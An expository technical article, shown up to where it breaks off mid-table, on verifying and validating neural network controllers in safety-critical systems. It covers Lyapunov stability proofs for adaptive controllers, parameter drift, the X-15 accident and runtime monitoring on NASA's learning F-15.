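# Verification and validation of neural network controllers in safety-critical systems

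## Neural network controllers and what has to be shown about them

A neural network controller is a program that reads measurements from a machine, such as an aircraft, a car or a drug pump, and computes the commands that control it. Most of its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Verification shows that the program meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification suits the machine and the conditions it will face. Engineers have verified and validated ordinary control software for decades, but much of what they learned is of little help with neural networks.

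### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. Its state is the list of numbers, such as position, speed and angle, that describes it at one moment. Sensors measure the state, the controller compares the measurement with the desired value and computes a command, and a motor, valve or rudder carries the command out. This changes the state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Plant and controller together form the closed loop. A slightly wrong command slightly changes the next measurement the controller receives, and the error then dies out or grows, depending on the design.

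The smallest useful example has a single number as its state: x, the distance from a target. At each step the command u simply adds to it:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

With the controller u = −0.5x, the distance halves at every step: 8, 4, 2, 1.

The factor 0.5 is the controller's gain. As Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, the most widely used conventional design adds three terms, proportional to the error, its integral over time and its rate of change. The example keeps only the first. If the gain is k, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), and the distance shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. A gain of 0.01 works, but very slowly. A gain of 2.5 multiplies the distance by −1.5 at each step, so a start at 1 leads to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, with each correction overshooting by more than the last. When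 the gains are fixed and the plant has a good linear model, textbook methods find the safe range, and the problem is largely solved.

### What a network is, and why anyone wants one in the loop

A neural network replaces −0.5x with a longer formula. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002) describes NASA networks that use tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Another common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next.

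Two ReLU neurons can reproduce the example controller exactly, since −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) = −0.5x. In practice, a training algorithm sets the weights by gradually adjusting them to reduce the gap between the network's output and the desired output on a set of examples. The trained network only approximates the desired function, so the example becomes u = −0.5x + e(x), where e(x) is an error that varies with x. Networks also get large quickly, even for simple systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that computes guaranteed bounds for networks, uses a similar system whose state is also a single number. Its network has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons, with 321 adjustable numbers in total.

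Engineers accept this because some plants respond in ways that no single gain fits. Near the speed of sound, for example, the right gains for an aircraft change rapidly with speed, and a network can represent a nonlinear relation between state and command. Other engineers use networks to save memory and time. Mackall and colleagues reproduce the requirements for a set of networks that had to replace aerodynamic tables on an F-15 research aircraft. The training data consisted of 34 sets of roughly 500 to 100,000 records each. The networks had to fit into less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory and run about 40 times a second, with worst-case errors below about 15 percent of a variable's range. They also had to be accurate enough to keep the aircraft stable, a separate requirement that is much harder to check. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks also replace a large table.

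A network can also replace a slow computation. In model predictive control, the controller searches at every step for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function over the next several steps. A network trained on precomputed solutions approximates the answer with a fixed number of multiplications.

A controller may also have to handle damage that nobody foresaw. Jacklin and colleagues point out that if an aileron stops working, the remaining control surfaces and the engines may still be enough to fly the aircraft, but only if the controller learns how to use them. They also warn against adopting learning too readily. Gain scheduling, in which engineers compute several sets of gains in advance and the flight computer picks one by airspeed and altitude, has worked well on many aircraft. It is inadequate in conditions that nobody anticipated.

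### Trained and adaptive controllers

A trained controller's weights stay fixed once it enters operation, while an adaptive controller keeps changing its weights as it runs. This difference matters more for verification than almost any other property of the network.

Suppose damage weakens the actuator in the example, so that only a fifth of each command takes effect: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2·u(t). The old gain of 0.5 now removes only 10 percent of the distance per step. An adaptive controller that detects this can raise its gain to 2.5 and halve the distance at each step again. But a gain of 2.5 made the healthy plant unstable, so a controller that wrongly infers this damage in a healthy actuator and raises its gain to compensate will destabilise the loop.

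Mackall and colleagues consider networks with fixed weights easier to verify because an engineer can compute the expected output for any input and compare it with the actual output. When a network keeps learning in operation, its weights become part of the system's state, and the learning process must be verified too. Jacklin and colleagues want proof that the learning converges, does so repeatably, remains stable, and is fast enough to be useful, which in an aircraft may mean within a few seconds. Restarting from a known set of weights is not sufficient, because a pilot may switch the adaptation on in mid-flight. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) excludes adaptive systems from its analysis on the ground that they add substantial complexity.

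The type of input a network receives also makes a large difference. Some controllers receive a few measured numbers, while others receive camera images, for example for taxiing or landing. In the one-number example, the allowed inputs are easy to specify as every x between −10 and 10. For a camera, somebody would have to specify which images can occur when x equals 10, in every light and weather. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes one way around this, which is to replace the camera with a learned image generator. This reduces the problem to one about the state, but anything proved this way depends on the generator.

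### Why ordinary software checks say little

NASA's engineers describe verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. In the example, a specification might require that from any start between −10 and 10, the state never leaves that range and ends up within 0.25 of the target. Verification means checking whether the closed loop meets this specification. Validation means checking whether x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) describes the real machine, and whether the state can start outside the specified range, for instance at 12.

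Conventional verification leans on three habits: tracing code to requirements, measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, and having people read it.

Tracing is central to DO-178, the aviation software standard. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), every line of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must trace forward to code. In a neural network, the code only multiplies, adds and applies the nonlinear function. The weights determine what the controller does, but in a controller with 321 of them, nobody can say which requirement the two-hundredth implements. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map weights to particular functions.

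Code coverage also fails for neural network controllers. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) sets out the usual measures. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage requires them to take every branch. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires them to show that each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own. In ordinary software, a gap in coverage points to a missing requirement or to code with no specified purpose.

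Running the two-neuron controller once, with x = 1, executes every line of its code and takes both branches of the ReLU function, because the first ReLU receives 1 and passes it on while the second receives −1 and outputs zero. Flipping the signs of the two output weights makes the controller compute +0.5x and drive the state away from the target, but the same test still reaches 100 percent code coverage. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that for most of the networks tested, a single randomly picked input reached full code coverage while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. It also describes a self-driving network that steered correctly on one road image but turned the wrong way into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy, even though both images run through the same program.

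Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test. This is closer to what determines the network's behaviour, but it is still far too easy to satisfy. In the example, x = 1 and x = −1 activate both neurons but do not distinguish the correct controller from the sign-flipped one. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports a similar result for a small digit-recognition network, where two inputs were enough for 100 percent coverage and the experiments found further wrong behaviour after that. More elaborate measures have followed, but there is no agreement on which to use. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one and found that it breaks basic rules for any coverage measure, including the rule that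 the order of the tests should not matter.

Human review has the same problem as tracing, since a reader cannot make sense of a table of weights. Static analysis tools, which search code for mistakes without running it, cannot find a bad weight, but engineers should keep using them because they can find errors such as an uninitialised variable in the network's code. A good average score on test data is not enough either. Mackall and colleagues caution that a low mean squared error does not show adequate training over the whole operating range. A network that fits −0.5x closely between −1 and 1, where most of its examples lay, may give any output at x = 8.

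*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) described network controllers as confined to the lowest levels of safety integrity because there were no methods to predict all their outputs. Testing cannot do this because it covers only finitely many inputs, and the example controller has infinitely many between −10 and 10.

### The properties to prove

The alternative is to treat the closed loop as a mathematical object and prove statements about every state in a range. Write the plant as f and the controller as π. The closed loop is then

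x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t)),

and Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls it a neural feedback loop when π is a network. In the example g(x) = 0.5x + e(x). Assume for now that somebody has shown the leftover error e(x) to be at most 0.1 in size for every x between −10 and 10.

**Stability** means that the state returns to its target and stays there. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

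V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

V(x) = x² works for the perfect controller, since each step cuts it to a quarter of its value. If V decreases by at least a fixed fraction at each step throughout a set of states that the loop never leaves, every starting state in that set leads back to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead back to the target. The guarantee for the trained controller is weaker, because its error of up to 0.1 can cancel the decrease once x is within 0.2 of the target. The argument therefore gives an ultimate bound, a limit within which the state eventually stays. From x = 8, the state is within 0.21 of the target after ten steps and remains within that distance.

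**Safety over a fixed time** means that no unsafe state occurs within a given number of steps. The tool is the reachable set, all the states the loop can enter from a set of starts X(0):

X(t+1) = { g(x) : x in X(t) }.

Computing the reachable set exactly is usually infeasible for a network, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. Starting states between 6 and 8 lead to states between 2.9 and 4.1 after one step, and between 1.35 and 2.15 after two. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the true set.

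**Safety without a time limit** needs an invariant set, a set S that the loop never leaves:

if x is in S, then g(x) is in S.

A state that starts between −10 and 10 stays in that range, because one step from anywhere in it lands between −5.1 and 5.1. A barrier function h describes a set like this by its sign. Here h(x) = 10 − |x| is zero or positive inside the range and negative outside, and the proof must show that once h is zero or positive, it never becomes negative. Safety in this sense and stability do not imply each other. A state could move around inside the range forever without settling, and a stable loop can pass through a forbidden state before it settles.

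All of these proofs come down to an inequality, F(x) > 0 for every x in some range B, which a program called a verifier tries to establish. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false inequality as proved. It typically achieves this by computing a number L with

L ≤ F(x) for every x in B,

and reporting a proof only when L is positive. If L is negative, the inequality may be false or the bound may merely be loose. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, an x in B with F(x) ≤ 0.

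The perfect example controller shows how loose a sound bound can be. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that the next state stays below 0.8. The command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges as if they were unrelated gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. This bound is sound but too loose to be useful here. Splitting the range of x into four equal pieces and repeating the sum on each lowers the worst upper limit to 0.75, which proves the claim. Li and colleagues' verifier processes tens of thousands of such pieces at once, with tighter bounds on each. It runs under a time limit, so even its complete mode can return without an answer.

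## Proving that a controller which learns in operation stays stable

The stability proof for an adaptive controller that uses a simple kind of network takes half a page of algebra. Most of the problems with the proof come from its assumptions.

### Cancelling an unknown force

Engineers often build such controllers using model reference adaptive control. They write a reference model, a simple equation for how the machine should respond to commands, and the controller adjusts itself until the real machine behaves like the model. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* describes a version that became the basis for the learning controller on NASA's modified F-15. In this version, a conventional controller acts on the difference between the aircraft's rotation rates and the reference model's. A model of the undamaged aircraft converts that controller's output into aileron,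 elevator and rudder commands, and a neural network adds a correction for any changes caused by damage.

The one-number example needs two changes to show how this works. Let x be the gap between the machine and its reference model, so that the target is still zero, and let time run continuously, so that dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The plant is

dx/dt = u + f(x),

where f is a force that nobody knows in advance. A network can represent most of it:

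f(x) = W·φ(x) + ε(x), with |ε(x)| at most e.

Here φ is a fixed function of the state, called a basis function, W is the best possible weight, and ε is the error that remains even with that weight. A real network has many basis functions and many weights, but the argument is the same with sums in place of products. The controller does not know W, so it works with a running estimate Ŵ:

u = −kx − Ŵ·φ(x)

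dŴ/dt = γ·φ(x)·x

The first term of the command is ordinary feedback with gain k, and the second cancels the currently estimated force. γ sets the speed of learning. If x stays positive while φ(x) is positive, the estimate must be too low to cancel the force, and the learning law raises it.

### The proof for one state

Substituting the command into the plant gives

dx/dt = −kx + (W − Ŵ)·φ(x) + ε(x).

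For a trained controller, a Lyapunov function needs to depend only on the state. Here it also has to count the error in the weight:

V = x²/2 + (W − Ŵ)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −kx² + (W − Ŵ)·φ(x)·x + ε(x)·x − (W − Ŵ)·φ(x)·x.

The second and fourth terms cancel. Engineers choose the learning law for exactly this reason, and the cancellation works without anyone knowing W. What remains is

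dV/dt = −kx² + ε(x)·x ≤ −|x|·(k|x| − e).

So V falls whenever |x| exceeds e/k. With k = 2 and e = 0.1, V falls whenever the state is more than 0.05 from its target. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) derives the same condition for a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, using a combination of the error and its rate of change in place of x.

### Parameter drift

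V can rise inside the band where |x| is below e/k. The band keeps the state bounded, but nothing bounds the weight.

Suppose φ(x) = x, the true W is zero, and the leftover force is a steady push of 0.1. With γ = 20, the learning law becomes dŴ/dt = 20x², which is never negative. The total feedback gain is K = 2 + Ŵ, and the push holds the state near 0.1/K, so the weight keeps climbing. Starting from Ŵ = 0, the gain follows K³ ≈ 8 + 0.6t, with t in seconds. It reaches about 8.5 after 1,000 seconds and 13 after an hour. Over that hour the state falls from 0.05 to 0.008, so anyone watching the tracking error would think the controller was improving.

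A high gain does no harm in this idealised plant. But if each command takes effect a tenth of a second late, the loop becomes unstable once K passes π/0.2, about 15.7, a little under two hours into the run. The growing oscillation then increases x², which makes the gain climb even faster. Control engineers call this parameter drift.

Sensor noise can cause similar trouble. Jacklin and colleagues note that once an adaptive controller performs well, its commands hardly change, and the learning algorithm starts relating tiny changes in command to measurement noise. Two common fixes are to switch learning off temporarily or to shake the controls deliberately so that the data stay informative (persistent excitation). Jacklin and colleagues regard both as ad hoc and very hard to verify. In the quadrotor simulation in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, some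 weights seemed to converge while others were still oscillating, which the bound on the tracking error allows.

### Leakage and its price

A standard cure, called sigma modification, makes the weight leak slowly toward zero:

dŴ/dt = γ·φ(x)·x − γσŴ

The same cancellation happens as before, but the leakage adds a term:

dV/dt = −kx² + ε(x)·x + σ(W − Ŵ)·Ŵ

Two inequalities deal with the last two terms. The product ε(x)·x is at most kx²/2 + e²/(2k), and (W − Ŵ)·Ŵ is at most |W|²/2 − |W − Ŵ|²/2. Together they give

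dV/dt ≤ −kx²/2 − σ|W − Ŵ|²/2 + e²/(2k) + σ|W|²/2,

and therefore

dV/dt ≤ −cV + d, with c = min(k, σγ) and d = e²/(2k) + σ|W|²/2.

Now V falls whenever it exceeds d/c, whether the excess comes from the state or from the weight, so the weight can no longer drift away. Because x²/2 is never larger than V, the state ends up within √(2d/c) of its target.

For k = 2, e = 0.1, γ = 20, σ = 0.1 and |W| = 1, we get c = min(2, 2) = 2 and d = 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.0525. The guaranteed ultimate bound is therefore √0.0525, or about 0.23, whereas the band was 0.05. Almost all of the increase comes from the leakage term σ|W|²/2. Even with a perfect network (e = 0), the guaranteed bound would still be about 0.22.

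Some of this comes from slack in the inequalities, but some of it is real. Suppose the unknown force is a steady push of 1 that the network can represent exactly, with φ(x) = 1, W = 1 and no leftover error. Without leakage, the controller learns the push and returns the state to zero. With leakage, the weight is constantly pulled toward zero, and only a nonzero state can offset that pull. The weight settles at 0.83 and the state at 0.083, which is outside the band.

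Reducing the leakage to σ = 0.01 lowers d to 0.0075, but it also lowers c to 0.2, so the bound grows to 0.27. For these values of k and γ, σ = 0.1 gives the smallest bound. Combining σ = 0.01 with a learning rate ten times higher, γ = 200, would reduce the bound to 0.087. On paper, faster learning always looks better, but a real loop has delays and noisy sensors, and fast learning makes it more sensitive to both.

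### Other ways to hold the weights

Projection, the most direct alternative, keeps the weight estimates within a range the engineer picks. When an update would push an estimate out of the range, the algorithm removes the outward part. Inside the range, the controller learns as before and keeps everything it has learned. However, the range must contain the true W. If the limit is 1 and damage produces a steady push of 1.5, the controller leaves 0.5 uncancelled and the state settles at 0.25.

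Narendra and Annaswamy proposed e-modification in 1987. It multiplies the leakage by the size of the tracking error, making the added term −γμ|x|Ŵ, so the leakage stops shrinking the learned weights when the error reaches zero.

Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic introduced the optimal control modification in a 2008 paper, from which Tiwari took the flight controller. They derived it by treating the choice of learning law as a problem of minimising tracking error. In the one-state example, the added term is −γνφ(x)²Ŵ/k, where ν is a setting. The damping is therefore strong where the basis function is large, which is also where learning is fastest. For very large γ, the estimate Ŵ·φ(x) approaches kx/ν, and the whole controller behaves like fixed feedback with gain k(1 + 1/ν). An engineer can use textbook methods to check whether the controller tolerates delays at that gain, and faster learning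 does not raise the gain.

The table shows where each rule ends up in the two cases above: the steady leftover push that caused drift, and the steady push of 1 that the network can learn. The numbers depend on the settings, which are illustrative.

| Rule | Final feedback gain in the drift case | Final state under the learnable push |
|---|---|---|
| No modification | grows without limit | 0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.083 |
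| Projection, \|Ŵ\| at most 1 | 3 | 0 |
| e-modification, μ = 0.1 | 2.41 | 0 |
| Optimal control modification, ν = 0.5 | 6 | 0.17 |

Projection and e-modification look best here only because the true weight lies inside the chosen range and the sensors are perfect. Engineers also combine rules, most often projection with leakage.

L1 adaptive control instead limits how the learned estimate can affect the plant. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes how the controller updates its estimate of the unknown force quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. This separates the speed of estimation from the speed of control and lets engineers compute robustness margins in advance.

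### Where the assumptions give way

The proof assumes |ε(x)| ≤ e, but a network can be guaranteed to meet this error bound only on a limited region of states. The argument looks circular because the proof that the state stays in that region uses the error bound.

Restricting the starting point removes the circularity. If the bound holds for |x| up to 1, it holds wherever V is below 0.5. With leakage, V falls whenever it exceeds d/c, about 0.026, so it cannot rise past 0.5. The controller starts with Ŵ = 0, so the weight error initially contributes 1/40 to V, and the guarantee covers starts with |x| up to about 0.97. If learning were slower, with γ = 1, the weight error alone would contribute 0.5 and the argument would cover no starts at all. A sudden failure in flight has the same effect, since it changes W and makes V jump.

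An actuator such as a rudder saturates when it reaches the limit of its travel, and the plant then no longer receives the command assumed in the proof. The error persists because of this limit, but the learning law keeps adjusting the network's weights as if they were the cause.

The plant may also contain dynamics that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein published the best-known counterexample in 1985. Their controller assumed a plant with a single slow response, and its adaptive law had a valid stability proof under that assumption. The actual plant also had a faster, well-damped response, of a kind that engineers routinely leave out of their models. With both responses, any feedback gain above about 17 makes the loop unstable. Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command and added a small sinusoidal disturbance of about 2.6 cycles per second to the measurement.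 The adaptive gains drifted past this limit, and the loop went unstable.

The result still mattered to NASA's neural flight controllers 25 years later. *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges* (Nguyen and Jacklin, 2010) examined how unmodelled dynamics affect the learning law. One response is to test a controller on a more demanding model than the one used in the proof. Gibson and Annaswamy designed an adaptive controller for a hypersonic vehicle using a model that ignored the bending of the airframe, then evaluated it with bending and time delays included.

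### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. The controller had no neural network and no stability proof. It monitored its own output for oscillation at frequencies where instability was likely, around half a cycle per second. It lowered its gains when it detected oscillation and raised them otherwise, which kept them close to the highest stable value. Pilots generally rated the aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially during re-entry.

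On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. It broke up, and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the flight in simulation. They had no flight recordings, so they took the sequence of events from the pilot's radio communication with the ground. An electrical disturbance had slightly degraded control during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading, paused at 15 degrees near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, then drifted further and entered a spin. The pilot recovered from the spin into an inverted dive, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate at a steady amplitude, which prevented any further recovery.

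Dydek and colleagues modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. Their simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, paused near 15 degrees, left its path near peak altitude and spun, while the adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation differed from the accident in two ways. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive in the real flight but normal in the simulation. The real aircraft also recovered from its spin, while the simulated one did not, which Dydek and colleagues attributed to recovery techniques that the pilot used and their controller lacked. The simulated conditions were sufficient for a similar loss of control, but nobody knows whether the real surface lost 80 percent of its effectiveness.

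They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that adds a learned correction to a conventional controller. The conventional controller's gains are computed at ten points along the planned flight, and the correction's parameters are kept within limits. Because the actuator limits are known, the controller can compute how much of the tracking error comes from saturation and learn only from the rest. In simulation, with the same 80 percent loss, this controller completed the flight even though its actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

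Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with such a controller. This conclusion is too strong, because they chose the failure after the fact, tested the redesign on the type of fault it was built to handle, and covered only one commanded flight path. The stability proof behind the controller is also narrower than the name "provably correct" suggests. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove that solutions stay bounded when the commands change slowly enough. Dydek and colleagues later described their work more modestly as an exercise in "how and what if" scenarios, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). The reasons for limiting the parameters and accounting for saturation do not depend on what caused the accident.

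### Having a computer check the proof

Tiwari used a computer to prove properties of the neural flight controller instead of deriving them by hand. The method, called bounded verification, fixes the form of the proof and leaves some numbers open. For each rotation axis the Lyapunov function has the form

V = E² + b·I²,

where E is the error in the rotation rate, I is its integral over time, and b is unknown. A program called QEPCAD, which decides statements about polynomials, then looks for values of b and the other constants that make V fall for every possible state, weight and type of damage.

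The first result assumes a limit on the network's approximation error, which is the difference between its correction and the true effect of the damage. If the square of this error never exceeds 1, then E² always returns to 1 or below, whatever the initial weights or basis functions. Tiwari next tried to prove, without assuming any limit on the approximation error, that E² always falls below a fixed multiple of its square. The proof failed in QEPCAD because V could fall arbitrarily slowly. Tiwari did prove a weaker version, with a factor of 0.05, in which E² only has to approach that level in the limit. Like the band e/k, both results bound the tracking error in terms of the approximation error, but they do not show that learning makes the approximation error small.

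The third result, which includes the learning law, shows that the aircraft and the weights settle together if the damage and the basis functions stay constant. Tiwari considers constant damage reasonable but calls constant basis functions a strong assumption. The latter assumption is very strong, because the basis functions depend on the aircraft's state and commands, which change throughout a flight.

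An advantage of this method is that it produces a certificate, here the function V, which anyone can check independently. Doing so by hand turns up a discrepancy. With proportional gain Kp, integral gain Ki and approximation gap δ,

dV/dt = −2Kp·E² + 2E·δ + 2(b − Ki)·E·I.

The integral I can take any value, so V is certain to fall only if b equals Ki. Tiwari reports b = 10, but the gains in the paper give a Ki of 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. Setting b to the right value on each axis fixes the first result. With those values, the smallest factor this argument supports in the second result is about 0.04 for roll, 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw, so the published 0.05 covers only roll. The errors are small and easy to fix, but they show that a machine-checked proof applies only to the numbers entered into it.

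Tiwari found QEPCAD unreliable in practice and noted that the verification tools of the time could fail on models with as few as five variables. Engineers can still use a certificate after the design stage by turning it into a monitor that checks the controller in operation.

Tiwari also examined recursive least squares, a standard algorithm for learning a model of the aircraft from measurements. If the measurements carry no information about the error in the current estimate, the estimate never improves. With random fluctuations of 0.1 percent added to such data, the error was still 10 percent after 10,000 steps. In Tiwari's model of one adaptive flight controller, the algorithm received almost exactly this kind of data.

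### Networks that learn in every layer

The cancellation in the one-state proof works because the force is linear in the weight. The force is also linear in the learned weights of a network in which only the last layer learns. In a deep network that learns in every layer, the weights multiply one another, so the force is no longer linear in them.

For example, a network might output a·b·x, where a and b are learnable weights whose ideal values are both 1. If both estimates are 0.5, the output at x = 1 is 0.25 instead of the ideal 1, a gap of 0.75. A first-order expansion around the estimates accounts for 0.5 of that gap and misses the other 0.25. If both estimates are 0.9, the gap is 0.19 and the expansion misses only 0.01.

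Recent proofs rely on this expansion. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains the usual argument. The network's derivatives with respect to its weights replace φ, the learning law cancels the first-order part, and the proof treats the remainder as a bounded disturbance. The approximation error is still bounded only on a limited region. The remainder grows roughly with the square of the weight error, so these proofs need strong enough gains, or initial weights close enough to the ideal ones, to limit it.

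*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. All its layers learn during flight, with no training beforehand. The learning law combines leakage with projection, and the constant in the proof is the d derived above plus a term for random disturbances. Because of those disturbances, the theorem guarantees only that the combined tracking and weight error will stay within a limit with a certain probability.

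Akbari and colleagues flew the controller outdoors for four minutes on a Freefly Astro, a commercial quadrotor almost a metre across. It followed a figure of eight with a root-mean-square error of 0.2175 metres, and after the first ten seconds the error mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. They say the flight validates the guarantee, but the guarantee is very weak at the settings they used. The leakage was one millionth, which, as in the one-state example, makes c tiny and the bound very large. With the flown values, and distances in metres, the theorem gives a limit of at least 100 on the combined error, and at that limit the guaranteed probability is zero. Guaranteeing a probability of 90 percent requires a limit above 300. The theorem also requires a condition on the gains that, with leakage this weak, could hold only if the network were almost exactly linear in its weights. The guarantee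 therefore doesn't explain the good tracking. Part of the explanation is surely the ordinary feedback term, and part is the autopilot, which received velocity commands from the transformer and kept the aircraft level.

Other work changes how the weights learn or which weights learn. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration to the weight updates, reduces it as learning progresses, and proves a bound that holds with a certain probability. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) extends the Lyapunov function with error terms for the weights of each layer. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) updates only one layer of a trained controller during operation, selected beforehand by estimating how much each layer contributes to compensating for faults. It proves an ultimate bound under actuator faults and disturbances, and its case study is a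 spacecraft that steers with four reaction wheels.

Two papers use recorded data to deal with uninformative measurements. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) feeds stored samples into an update law that also has projection and leakage, so the system does not have to be excited constantly. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, replays stored stretches of motion and proves that the weight error stays bounded. This result concerns learning a model of the plant and assumes that another controller already keeps the state bounded, so it does not prove the plant stable. Patil tested the method on four simulated systems, and with noisy velocity measurements it had the lowest median prediction error on three of them. Patil also notes that without informative data, no learning law can locate the weights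 more precisely than the range that projection allows.

Other quadrotor flights give better evidence that adaptation is useful. He, Choudhary and Shi (2024), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, first trained a network on recorded flights to predict disturbances, then let all its layers adapt in flight. In strong, changing wind, this method outperformed other adaptive controllers by 19 to 39 percent. Starting from a trained network should also help the proof, because the weights begin closer to their ideal values and the neglected remainder is smaller. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapts only 100 parameters, about 1 percent of the number of weights in the network. With a payload that raised the quadrotor's mass by 35 percent, adaptation improved position tracking by 21 percent on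 a figure of eight and 26 percent on a circle. A conventional control method ran alongside to add robustness.

Protoulis and Alexandridis (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, chose a simpler network to get a fuller guarantee. They use radial basis functions, which each respond mainly to states near their own centre, and the controller learns both the weights and a worst-case value for the approximation error. Their Lyapunov analysis includes limits on the state and shows that the closed loop stays bounded. A model predictive controller then chooses the commands under a constraint that preserves the stability guarantee from the analysis. They tested it on a custom-built quadrotor that had to follow changing attitudes. Tracking attitude tests the learning harder than sending velocity commands to an existing autopilot, because the controller itself has to keep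 the aircraft upright.

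## Detecting abnormal inputs and unreliable learning in operation

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers rely on assumptions that a failure in flight can make false. Engineers therefore add monitors, programs that check the network's inputs, learning and output while the controller runs. Researchers developed several for NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a programme that flew learning networks on a modified F-15.

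### NASA's learning F-15

The aircraft had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, which included an extra pair, called canards, ahead of the wings. Four redundant computer channels ran the flight-critical software. The learning networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so their output needed checking for hardware faults as well as bad learning.

In the first generation, a network trained in advance supplied the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly forces and moments respond to changes such as a movement of the tail. A conventional controller computed its gains from these derivatives. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that engineers had trained the network on data for the wrong engine nozzles and discovered the mistake only after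 the 1999 flights, in which pitch handling was poor. When NASA revived the programme in 2001, it left the mistake in place to see whether a learning system would detect it.

In the learning system, an estimation algorithm computed the derivatives from flight measurements, and a second network, a dynamic cell structure, learned how they differed from the pretrained values. In the summer of 2003 the aircraft flew with both running, but the controller did not use their output. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the estimated effect of angle of attack on pitching moment differed from the pretrained value by more than half. In a simulator, adding the flight-estimated corrections improved the predicted pitch handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best standard grade. These results are good evidence for the estimates but much weaker evidence for the safety of the closed loop, because the learning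 never influenced the aircraft.

The second generation ran in closed loop in 2006, with three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, adding corrections directly to the commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of errors, commands and a few measurements. The learning law used e-modification, limited the weights, and ignored small errors that fell within dead zones. Engineers set each dead zone to 120 percent of the error they saw in simulations of moderately aggressive manoeuvres without a failure.

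The team simulated two failures in flight. The first changed the multiplier, normally 1, on the feedback from angle of attack to the canards, which made the aircraft less stable. The second froze the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, at its trim position or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced half the normal pitching moment and more roll than pitch.

Two test pilots flew in formation and tracked a target through a 3g turn. They rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings below 4 count as Level 1. The table shows some of the fine-tracking ratings from Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

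| Failure and task | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier −0.5, formation | A | 3 | 2 |
| Canard multiplier −0.5, formation | B | 4 | 2 |
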